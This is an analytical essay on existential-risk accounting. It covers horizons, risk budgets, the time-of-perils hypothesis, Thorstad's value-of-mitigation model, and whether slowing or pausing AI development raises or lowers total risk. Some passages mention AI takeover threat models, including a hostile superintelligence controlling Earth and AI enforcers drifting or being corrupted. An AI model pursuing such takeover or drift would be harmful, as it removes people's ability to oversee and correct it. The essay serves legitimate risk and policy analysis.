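Conservation biologists face the same choice when they measure a species' chance of surviving until some date. Hartig and Drechsler (2008) point out in *The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning* that a short horizon works like a high discount rate, because it ignores everything that happens later. For a single species with a constant yearly risk, the horizon doesn't affect which plan is best. But it can matter when a planner divides money between two species to maximise the expected number of survivors. In one of their examples, the planner should concentrate on the endangered species if the horizon is short and on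 the more secure species if it is long.

The reversal disappears if the planner wants to maximise the chance that *both* species survive. Humanity's situation is more like this, because humanity has to survive every danger it faces. If all the risks are constant, the policy with the lowest combined risk is therefore best at every horizon. The horizon matters for policies like A, whose risk changes over time. Hartig and Drechsler call the choice of horizon a "normative decision", which science can't settle. An assessor can at least report the totals for several horizons to show where the ranking changes.

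### Counting the years instead

Expected survival time, which is 1/r at a constant risk r, can be calculated without picking a date. It also rises when a catastrophe is postponed, even if nobody can prevent it. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (2015) uses it to calculate how far a civilisation could prolong its survival if empty space might decay at any time. Settlements that the expansion of the universe has carried far enough apart would face this danger independently. With two of them, the average time until both are gone is up to 1.5 times the average for one. With a hundred, the same arithmetic gives up to 5.2 times.

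The main drawback is that a small chance of an enormously long future can dominate the average. A gamble with a 99% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of a billion years gives an average of ten million years, but few people would choose it over a guaranteed million. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers a more extreme gamble, with a 99.9% risk of extinction, and finds that, by common-sense intuition, no future is good enough to justify taking that risk instead of a guaranteed utopia on an ordinary human scale.

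Average survival time can also be infinite even when catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If the risk in each century is 1% divided by the century's number, the chance of survival falls so slowly that the average is infinite. Halving the risk in every century also gives an infinite average. Standard arithmetic has only one positive infinity, so the two averages count as equal, even though the chance of surviving to any given date is higher with the halved risk.

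*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) proposes a remedy using *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. For example, 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the value ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the value 2ω. Applied to survival, this method gives a policy with a chance P of lasting for ever an expected future of roughly P × ω centuries. That is 0.98ω if a 1% risk halves each century and 0.90ω if it falls by a tenth each time. A constant 1% risk gives only about 100 centuries. We can therefore rank policies that might last for ever by their all-time probability, and policies that can't, like A and B, by their average survival. But this makes the problem with gambling worse, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting for ever ranks above any guaranteed finite future.

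None of these measures accounts for how good the future is. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would make civilisation 5% worse for ever. If a perfect future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government would still be the better choice under Bostrom's rule of thumb, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. A risk budget has the same flaw if people use it to choose between policies instead of only to rule some out.

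### Sharing the budget

If humanity agreed on an all-time risk budget of 10%, Ord's estimate of one in six for this century would already exceed it. Equal shares of any size above zero would also add up to infinity over an endless series of generations, so later generations have to get less.

One simple rule would let each century use a tenth of the cumulative hazard that remains. The first century could run a risk of 1.05%, the second 0.94% and the third 0.85%. The budget would never run out, but the first ten centuries would use 65% of it, and the hundredth would have to keep its risk to about one in three million. People now alive could defend this by saying that they know least about safety, so cutting risk is hardest for them, and that their descendants will inherit whatever they learn. But they would be judging a rule that favors them, and the people who get the smaller shares can't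 object.

Later generations also have nothing to offer the present one in exchange for restraint. If the future lasted only a thousand centuries, an equal split of the allowed risk would give each century about a one in 9,500 chance of catastrophe. The present generation could take a hundred times its share, and nobody could punish it for doing so.

Each generation can also restart the budget. Suppose every century adopts a new 10% budget for the whole future and uses only the first share, 1.05%. Each century keeps to the rule, but together they run a constant risk, which makes catastrophe eventually certain. To prevent this, each generation would have to count the risks its ancestors took, even though it has already survived them. An all-time budget therefore sets different limits for two generations with the same technology and dangers simply because one was born later.

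Concern for descendants helps less than one might hope. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people who care about their whole dynasty. If births exactly replace deaths, the rate at which they discount their descendants' welfare equals the extinction hazard, as in the Stern Review. With a 1% yearly hazard, a descendant's welfare a century from now gets only 37% of full weight, compared with 90% at the Review's 0.1%. A higher risk therefore gives people less reason to protect the future, because there is less of it to protect. (If the dynasty grows faster than the hazard can offset, say by 2% a year against a 1% risk, the expected total is infinite and this reasoning no longer applies.)

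A risk taken now endangers more when the expected future is longer. A generation therefore has good reason to save the risk budget for its successors if it trusts them to stay safe, and much less reason if it doesn't.

A generation can't force its successors to keep to a risk budget, but it can make safety easier for them to achieve. A discovery that halves every later risk helps even people who have never heard of the budget, as long as they don't respond by taking twice as many risks.

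## What changes if the danger is temporary?

Two paths can carry almost the same risk over a century but lead to very different futures. With a short peril, the risk is 2% a year for ten years and 0.001% a year after that. With a steady risk, it is 0.2% a year forever.

| Time from now | Total risk, short peril | Total risk, steady risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 2% |
| 100 years | 18% | 18% |
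| 1,000 years | 19% | 86% |
| 10,000 years | 26% | Almost 100% |

A government that looked only ten years ahead would judge the temporary danger nine times as great as the steady risk. The two cumulative risks become equal after about a century. By then the temporary danger is nearly over, while the steady risk keeps adding up.

The short peril is an example of a *time of perils*, a limited period of high existential risk followed by lasting low risk. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that on many planets a species discovers science, gains the power to destroy itself almost at once, and then either limits how its members use that power or dies out. Parfit later wrote that people now live at the "hinge of history", and that humanity's most dangerous period could be over within a few centuries. Ord calls this period the precipice and dates its start to the first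 atomic bomb test in 1945.

An estimate of this century's risk can't show which path humanity is on. Ord's one in six would fit either of them.

### What is it worth to make one century safer?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks how the value of reducing existential risk depends on what happens later. The argument starts from what Thorstad calls the Simple Model, which is due to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and every catastrophe is extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

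v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks as they were. Their chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. If they do get through, they have this century's value plus the whole future after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The cut is therefore worth

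f × r × v/r = f × v

The result doesn't depend on the risk r. A higher risk gives people more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future they save in the same proportion. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one more century, because the next one is as dangerous as before.

This is awkward for people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Thorstad considers several ways to reconcile these beliefs. One is to assume that later centuries are worth more than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If it grows with the cube, the figure is 60.5. Another is to assume that today's work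 reduces the risk in all centuries. Even a permanent cut from 20% to 2%, which would be an astonishing achievement, is worth only 45 times the value of the present century in the Simple Model. None of these figures comes near the enormous values that some philosophers put on reducing existential risk.

A time of perils does much better. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls for good to a much lower level s. Write V_safe for the value of a future at that lower level, v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

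f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The term before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than one century. The term after it is the extra chance of surviving this century (f × r), times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the future beyond them. This second term is large only if the dangerous period is short, since each additional dangerous century multiplies the term by 1 − r, and the later risk is very low, since otherwise the future beyond the danger is unlikely to last long.

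Thorstad works this out for a cut from 20% to 18%. The values are in present centuries.

| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of peril | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for a two-century peril and a later risk of 0.1%. The formula and the draft's own table give 16, and the 160 belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.)

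An example in the paper illustrates the first condition. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should spend a great deal on getting through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

Thorstad concludes that pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it, but in the time-of-perils model that depends on how long the peril lasts. If it lasts one century, the important term is f × r × V_safe, so a proportional cut is worth more when the risk is higher. If it lasts N centuries, the term rises with the risk until the risk per century reaches 1/N, which is 50% for two centuries. The dangers people expect from AI would mostly come within a few years or decades, and for perils that short, higher risk strengthens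 the case for reducing it, as most people would guess.

### A limited total, with more to lose

If the danger is temporary, a high yearly risk no longer implies eventual catastrophe. The short peril's 2% yearly risk lasts only ten years, so compounding it over a century would overstate the total. The AI Futures Project's cap of 1% a month makes sense only if the danger is temporary, because a permanent risk at that level would make catastrophe almost certain.

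But when the danger is temporary, each percentage point of risk also takes away more of humanity's expected future. On the short peril, humanity can expect to survive for about 82,000 years on average, so an extra percentage point of risk this year reduces that by about 800 years. On the steady path, the average is only 500 years, and the same percentage point reduces it by five. By the earlier rule for comparing a year's benefits with its risk, AI would have to provide about 160 times as much benefit on the short peril to justify the same risk. So anyone who defends a dangerous decade by saying it will soon be over is also giving a reason to make it as safe as possible.

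A limit that ignores how the risk changes over time can lead to the wrong choice. A cap of 1% a year rules out the short peril but allows the steady risk, which will almost certainly end in catastrophe within a few thousand years. A limit on lifetime risk does reflect the difference between the two. A child born today faces a risk of about 18% over 80 years on the short path and 15% on the steady one. For a child born ten years from now, the risk falls to 0.08% on the short path but is still 15% on the steady one. The short peril therefore exceeds a 1% lifetime limit only for people who live through the dangerous decade, while the steady risk exceeds it for every generation.

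Most people will be unsure whether the danger will ever end. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that the 2% yearly risk falls to 0.001% after ten years, and that otherwise it stays at 2%. Humanity then survives for about 8,200 years on average, so an extra percentage point of risk this year still shortens that average by around 80 years. Yet the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years is 92%. Even a small chance of lasting safety therefore makes added risk today very harmful, but it is nowhere near enough to make the total risk acceptable. Using the hypothesis that the danger is temporary to argue for taking risks requires much more confidence in it than using it to argue for caution.

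### Wisdom, wealth and other planets

Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary, mainly because the risk comes from technology, which keeps advancing. He argues that the risk should therefore rise unless people learn to manage it better.

Humans have been around for some 300,000 years, so the risk must have been low for nearly all of that time. If it is high now, it may fall again or stay high, and neither outcome looks obviously stranger than the other. This is a fair answer to the objection that a temporary rise would be bizarre in itself, but it is little help in estimating how likely the risk is to fall, since whatever raised it is still here.

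Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will reduce the risk by growing wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individual people stay much as they are. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how such growth would cut the risk by the required factor of hundreds or thousands. With greater unity, for example, a country with 5% of the world's population might start to care about everyone, but it would then have at most twenty times as many people to protect. (Thorstad says many countries are that large, but only India and China are.) A twentyfold cut would lower the short peril's 2% yearly risk to 0.1%, and at that rate the chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years is still 63%.

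The estimate is too harsh in one respect, because it includes how much more a united world would care about safety but leaves out how much more it could do. Countries in an arms race may take risks that they all regret and would stop taking if they could trust one another. Unity could remove that problem without making anyone more altruistic. Thorstad's complaint about missing details is harder to answer. Some countries have appointed commissioners for future generations, but voters would probably throw out a government that was far more patient than they are.

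Wealth might help too, and the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has built a model in which it eventually drives the risk towards zero. As people get richer, they value another holiday less and staying alive more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad first objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas people who think existential risk is high mostly fear AI and engineered diseases, and those dangers grow with technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, but safety benefits the whole world, so each country is tempted to let the others pay for it. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and since dangerous asteroids are very rare, Ord and others think that developing such a system now would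 be a bad idea. That example is unusual, though, since safety measures such as better air filters seem very hard to turn into weapons.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to do it. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 this century, so removing it entirely would barely change his total of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a hostile superintelligence in control of Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". A colony on Mars might do better against a pandemic, because its people would live behind airlocks and might hear about an outbreak on Earth before it reached them. Settlements around other stars could have years of warning, but they are probably many centuries away, too late to make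 the period of danger short.

*Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, by the researcher Carl Shulman (2022), lists more reasons the danger may be temporary. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation could make people safe from engineered diseases. Neutral countries could learn to survive a nuclear winter, and local manufacturing could let an economy regrow from a small surviving region. Shulman also expects wealth to protect people from natural disasters and space settlements to survive a local collapse. He expects aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend) to block misaligned AI, and technology to keep good policies in place for extremely long periods.

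Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a state if civilisation survives the next few centuries, and points out that certainty isn't necessary. If a safe civilisation would last a million years, a 50% chance of reaching safety still gives an average of 500,000 years. Thorstad's argument against the enormous value of reducing risk therefore works only if safety is almost certainly out of reach. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point, citing the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to be nearly sure that humanity will survive a billion years or nearly sure that it won't.

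The essay Shulman was answering, *The discount rate is not zero*, accepts that people could become resilient to natural dangers but calls it unrealistic to expect the risk to fall to zero. Several of the reasons on Shulman's list are convincing for the dangers they address, but most of the list describes ways for some people to survive a disaster and rebuild. These would do little against an AI that hunted down the survivors or a government that nobody could remove. Only the last two items on the list address those dangers, and both depend on AI.

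### Does a century have a risk at all?

Another reply to Thorstad is that it may not make sense to assign each century a rate of risk. If most of the danger from AI is a step hazard, meaning one that comes from moving to a more capable technology, then it can fall sharply once the step is over, even if no one has become wiser.

Suppose that building the first superintelligence carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and that nothing else is dangerous. Suppose also that there is a one in three chance that people build it this century, and if they don't, a one in four chance in the next, then one in five, and so on. This century's risk of catastrophe is then 17%. The total risk is 42% after ten centuries and 49% after a hundred, and it never passes 50%. Compounding 17% per century would wrongly give 84% after ten centuries and near certainty after a hundred.

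In this example, the danger ends on a single day, but a forecaster who doesn't know the day would estimate a risk that falls gradually. Given survival until then, the estimate is 10% for the second century and 1.3% for the tenth. So a forecaster can be certain that the danger is temporary and still be unable to name a century by which it will be over. It therefore makes more sense to ask how dangerous the step is and what the world will be like afterwards than to demand proof that risk will be tiny by a particular date, as Thorstad's two conditions tend to require.

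Nuclear weapons show why the second of those matters. Their invention was also a step, and the danger it created has lasted for 81 years. If superintelligence also creates a lasting danger, we will still face risk every year after we get through the transition.

Humanity may also face more than one dangerous period. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, extends Ord's model to cover several "great filters", periods of high risk separated by calm stretches. After AI, for example, humanity might have to escape a dying Sun or deal with hostile aliens. A time of perils is the case with exactly one filter. A shorter version of the report, *How bad would human extinction be?*, calls the great filters hypothesis more general "and thus more plausible". That is true in the weak sense that "one or more filters" can't be less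 likely than "one filter", but it isn't evidence that there will be a second.

Dangerous periods that keep returning are no better than a steady risk. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were 2% for ten years of every century and 0.001% in the other ninety, the total risk over a thousand years would be 87%. A steady risk of 0.2% a year gives 86%.

Muñoz Morán also divides time into years instead of centuries and lets a safety measure last for any number of them. One example assumes that the universe lasts 10,000 years and that the risk is 0.2229% a year for the first century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. A measure that halves the risk for only the first five years is then worth 28.6 years of the world as it is today. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year, the same measure would be worth about 2.5 years.

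The report compares different futures for a far weaker measure, which removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. If every year is equally valuable, the measure is worth about four hours of the present world under constant risk, 3.2 days in a time of perils, and 2.7 days if a second filter follows. Assumptions about growth matter far more. In a time of perils, the measure is worth about six million times as much if the value of the future grows with the cube of time as it is if every year has the same value.

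A measure's value also depends on how long it works. In the time of perils, extending the effect from five years to fifty makes the measure ten times as valuable, but extending it from fifty to five hundred only a little more than doubles its value, because by then most of the danger has passed. If the effect lasts 2,000 years, a second filter makes the measure *more* valuable, since it helps with that one too. Muñoz Morán doubts that many measures will work for more than fifty years. An asteroid shield might last for thousands, but the next government could repeal a law restricting AI computing power.

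### Would advanced AI end the danger?

Thorstad leaves this question to a footnote, saying it would take too long to settle. Much of the disagreement depends on the answer, because many people who fear AI also expect it to make humanity safe if it goes well.

Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, by David Bernard, divides this view into 18 premises. Six are about the danger today, five about AI's ability to remove it, five about whether the long future will be good, and two about ethics. If all 18 are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the view has a 0.0004% chance of being true. At 75% each, it has a 0.56% chance.

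Those figures are too low for the question here, because only five of the premises are about AI's ability to reduce risk. The others, on matters such as the welfare of farm animals and how to count future lives, don't affect whether AI ends the danger. An aligned AI has to be able to deal with the other existential risks, stop misaligned AI, stay aligned indefinitely and never fall into the wrong hands, and there must be no unknown danger that catches everyone by surprise. If each premise has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 3%. At 75% it is 24%, and at 90% it is 59%. The true joint chance is higher than this multiplication suggests because, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, the premises tend to be true or false together. For example, an AI that could prevent every pandemic could probably also stop a weaker AI. Rethink Priorities describes the premises as placeholders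 and doesn't defend any particular probabilities.

The most familiar way for the danger to end is better defence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces individual speakers' arguments about AI risk, including five who reasoned that superintelligence could deal with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, and would therefore be more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. For the danger to end, superintelligence would have to deal with such threats as well as being safe itself. Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of this century's risk to AI, and about 3 each to engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers. If AI were harmless but did nothing to reduce the other dangers, a risk of about 7% per century would remain, and humanity would last only about fourteen centuries on average.

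Defenders may not gain the advantage in every field. In computer security, AI can find a flaw and send a repair to millions of machines in a day, whereas vaccines take longer to manufacture and give to people. Rethink Priorities sees two ways to remove the threat from biological weapons. Either the technology turns out to favour defenders, which nobody can know yet, or AI prevents anyone from making the weapons, which might take more surveillance than people would tolerate. Developers might also have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it safe, which might leave it too weak to provide this protection.

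Nielsen (2025) goes further in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than rogue AI. On this view, even an AI that does as it is told would be dangerous, because some people will tell it to do terrible things. Nielsen adds that much work on alignment, though well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. The argument shows that solving alignment would not be enough to make risk fall, though not that risk must rise, since people could also use the same power to defend themselves. In the worst case, new dangers keep pace with growth. When Growiec and Prettner model a risk that rises as AI produces more, extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth brings it closer.

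AI might also make good institutions last. Human treaties break down because governments change and officials die or forget. Shulman imagines the same AI police systems enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. This is less absurd than it sounds, because software can be copied exactly and checked against the original, but it is still largely speculation. Holden Karnofsky, whose "most important century" essays emphasized such stability, calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

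The risk that the enforcing AI fails also compounds. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that it drifted from its purpose or that somebody corrupted it, the chance of this happening within a thousand years would be 63%. To keep the risk as low as in the later years of the short peril, the combined chance of all such failures would have to stay below one in 100,000 a year.

The remaining mechanism is a single controlling power, which could be a government, an alliance or an AI. Without rivals, it would not be in an arms race and could ban any technology it thought too dangerous. If several powers each had an obedient AI instead, the result could resemble nuclear deterrence, with the danger of war replacing the danger of losing control of AI. Rethink Priorities warns that AI could make great-power wars harder to prevent by speeding up arms races.

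Handing control to a single power would replace a continuing risk with a one-time risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the power becomes a tyranny that nobody can ever remove, and that otherwise humanity is safe. The total risk is then 10% however long the future lasts, while a steady risk of 0.2% a year passes 10% after 53 years. Judged only by total risk over a long future, the single power is clearly the better choice. But a permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, and a power strong enough to resist rebels and rivals could also resist attempts to correct its mistakes. People would have to judge whether the chance of tyranny is 10% or 60% before handing over control, because afterwards they couldn't act on a better estimate.

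## Does slowing AI development raise or lower the total?

A company that takes longer to make the same advance can lower its risk in every month and still raise its total risk, because it is exposed for more months. Suppose running today's models carries a state hazard of 0.5% a month, and building much more capable ones carries a total step hazard of 0.3, however long the work takes. Over 18 months, the state hazard adds up to 0.09, so the cumulative hazard is 0.39 and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.39), or 32%. Over 36 months, the state hazard doubles to 0.18 and the step hazard stays at 0.3, so the total risk rises to 38%.

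| Path | State hazard | Step hazard | Average hazard per month | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.09 | 0.30 | 2.2% | 32% |
| 36 months, no safety gain | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.3% | 38% |
| 36 months, both hazards halved | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.7% | 21% |

A regulator who looked only at monthly figures would prefer the second path to the first, even though its total risk is higher. On the third path, people use the added time to make AI safer, and the total falls to 21%. If that work cuts both hazards by 19%, the total is the same with or without the delay.

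Stopping for good would avoid the step hazard, but today's models would still be running and adding risk. At 0.5% a month, the total risk would reach 32% after six and a half years. Beyond that point, a halt is riskier than the fast path, provided the danger on the fast path ends once the advance is complete.

### The case for speed

The fullest argument that faster progress can be safer comes from the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They object that earlier economic models treat a world without further progress as perfectly safe, when some dangerous technology already exists. A 2024 version of the paper, also by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, sets out the mathematics. In the basic model the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, so the cumulative hazard can be added up over levels of technology instead of years:

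H = sum over all levels of (hazard rate at that level × time spent at that level)

Moving twice as fast halves the time spent at each level. In the earlier example of a short peril, with a 2% yearly risk for ten years, doubling the pace would cut the total risk from 18% to 10%, while halving the pace would raise it to 33%.

If this sum is infinite, catastrophe is certain even with a temporary burst of progress. If it is finite, a temporary burst lowers the all-time risk. A permanent speed-up can sometimes make an infinite sum finite, which makes survival possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can still make a catastrophe happen sooner.

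Their second model gives a reason to expect safety eventually. Technology raises both output and the hazard, and a government can reduce the hazard by giving up some consumption. A poor society gives up none, because it needs the consumption and has less to lose, so the hazard rises. It later falls because, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, richer people spend more of their income on safety. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have applied the idea to pollution. Thorstad's complaint that the model blames consumption for the hazard was about an earlier draft. In this version, the hazard also rises with technology.

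The hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving forever only if risk aversion, in Jones's sense, is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/time, which is slightly too slow.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation in which the yearly risk is now about 0.1%, the figure used in the Stern Review. The risk rises for about another 25 years, peaks below 0.2% and then slowly falls, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving forever. Jumping ten years ahead in technology today would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

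If technology stopped at today's level instead, the 0.1% yearly risk would continue and catastrophe would eventually be certain. But with the same settings, the total risk would take more than two centuries to exceed the total with continued growth. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and a high peak lies ahead. In this model, stagnation does lower the total risk over the next hundred years, but it raises the total over all time.

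### When faster progress is more dangerous

The basic result requires every technology to speed up together. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, safety tools and policies improve on their own schedule, dividing the hazard by the square of time, while dangerous technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time. The total hazard is then finite. If people speed up only the dangerous technology, so that it grows faster than in proportion to time, the total becomes infinite and the chance of surviving for ever falls to zero. AI could easily be like this, since faster AI research doesn't automatically speed up courts, treaties or safety testing.

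Step hazard also weakens the case for speed because rushing may make each step more dangerous. Suppose ten experiments each carry a 1% risk. The total risk is 9.6% whether a company runs them one or two at a time, as long as each remains equally dangerous. But if running two at once quadruples the monthly hazard instead of doubling it, the total rises to 18%. This might happen if the same few people have to check every experiment.

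The 2025 version allows for both kinds of hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM, that the growth rate with the least total risk may be finite, but is above zero if there is any state risk at all. 2PM takes the paper to show that slowing progress "usually increases the total probability of civilizational failure", but that doesn't follow, because the best speed could be above zero and still be far below the current speed of AI development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the best rate "may easily be high", but they are writing about technology as a whole.

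They assume that governments, even impatient ones, strike the best balance between consumption and safety. If policy is bad enough for long enough, faster progress can raise the total risk. They also don't oppose regulating dangerous technologies, since in their model wealth reduces the risk mainly by making people willing to accept strict regulation.

### Adding safety research to the model

The proposals of 2026 would slow AI development and let safety research catch up. In July, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to develop ways of pacing automated AI research together with other countries, according to IFP, a policy institute. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that slowing down could give safety work an extra year or two.

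Gan models what that time would be worth. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when it beats top experts at nearly all mental work. Better models speed up research, so the company covers the second half of that distance in the last three of 18 months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model:

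hazard rate = (state hazard at F + step hazard at F × speed) × e^(−S)

Most of the important numbers are judgements from the AI Futures Project's worked example, including the 18 months, the 75% risk at full speed and the cut to 40% under a safety regime. Gan also assumes, among other things, that computing power doubles every six months and that three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. To calculate how productive safety research would have to be, Gan treats the safety regime as a year's pause at the start. For the risk to fall to 40%, each month of research at the normal 5% share must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

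If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down mostly raises the total risk, as in the second row of the table above. The AI Futures Project suggested reserving 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. In Gan's version of this rule, the transition takes 30 months and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. Restricting companies to older models for AI research raises the chance by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous to run.

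A year's pause at the very start is an exception, lowering the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. The company keeps adding computing power during the pause, so it gets through the dangerous stages faster afterwards. This benefit would shrink or reverse if going faster made each step more dangerous. The AI Futures Project shares that worry, because computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast transition when the agreement ends.

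### Promising both safety and speed

A government might want to promise that the monthly hazard will stay under a ceiling and that no advance will come more than a year late, so that a rival country can't take the lead. Gan sets the ceiling at 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, which is close to the AI Futures Project's proposed 1%.

Without any safety research, the most capable model would have a state hazard 57 times the ceiling. Research would have to halve that hazard 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling. Even with all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 available months. If a month of normal research removed less than about 4.8% of later hazard, instead of 8.3%, it would be impossible to keep both promises under any rule.

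In Gan's solution, *learn-then-replay*, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first year, then follows the full-speed path exactly one year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, the capability research that used to take half of it now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises as long as a month of normal research removes at least 5.8% of later hazard. Gan calls this minimum the plan's productivity bound.

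| Policy | Monthly effect of normal safety research | Total risk | Five-year value of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 8.3% | 75% | None |
| Learn-then-replay, at its productivity bound | 5.8% | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan | 8.3% | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest version, with 7.5 months of learning | 8.3% | 8% | 4.1% |

The full plan would give customers no computing power for the first 30 months. A company without customers would have trouble paying for computing power that doubles every six months, but Gan assumes the growth continues regardless. The cheapest version avoids part of this problem by giving customers 39% of computing power once development resumes.

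The totals are low because of the plan, not the 4.9% ceiling. A company that stayed at that ceiling for 30 months would create a 77% risk.

All these totals, like the AI Futures Project's 75%, count hazard only until the transition ends. Gan assumes that AIs that match experts and remain under control could then help make their successors safe. That is a big assumption, because at the productivity bound the final model still has a state hazard of about 2.5% a month. Without further safety progress, using it for another year would carry a 26% risk.

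### Companies that race

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the model, racing takes them through the transition in 18 months with a 75% risk. A common limit on the share of computing power they use for capability research, set to suit the three companies jointly, would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

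Gan chose the strength of the competition in this model to match the 18 months, so that figure is an input. The 69 months excludes the benefits customers would lose by waiting and any harm to people outside the companies. A limit that counted everyone could be longer or shorter.

If only one of the three companies adopts the common limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than if all three adopt it. Gan also expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit. Even without a speed limit, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research would lower the racing risk from 75% to 54%.

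In this model, the companies would also slow to the common pace if they published every discovery immediately, since none could get ahead. In practice, they publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### Countries that race

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses these estimates in a model where 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. The follower slows down as it catches up because there is less left to copy.

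A rule that makes the leader safer can make the world less safe if the follower keeps racing. In Gan's simulation, a monthly ceiling and a ban on using recent models for research both have this effect because they slow the leader late in the transition, when a follower that catches up would also have very capable systems.

A joint pause avoids this, but it gets harder to keep up over time. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a country that secretly restarted could reach the frontier sooner. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. With less time to respond, each side has to monitor the other more closely, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, the pause can last 25.5 months,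 and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

Under the AI Futures Project's own plan, the United States and China would pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's dates suggest that monitoring would have to become much cheaper or quicker as the pause went on. The dates rest on assumed costs and benefits, so they don't show that a five-year pause is impossible.

### How much safety does a month buy?

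Whether to wait another month depends on three quantities. One is the share of later hazard that a month's safety work removes. The others are the hazard of running the current model for that month and the hazard still to come. A short pause lowers the total if

share of later hazard removed per month > hazard of waiting a month ÷ hazard still to come

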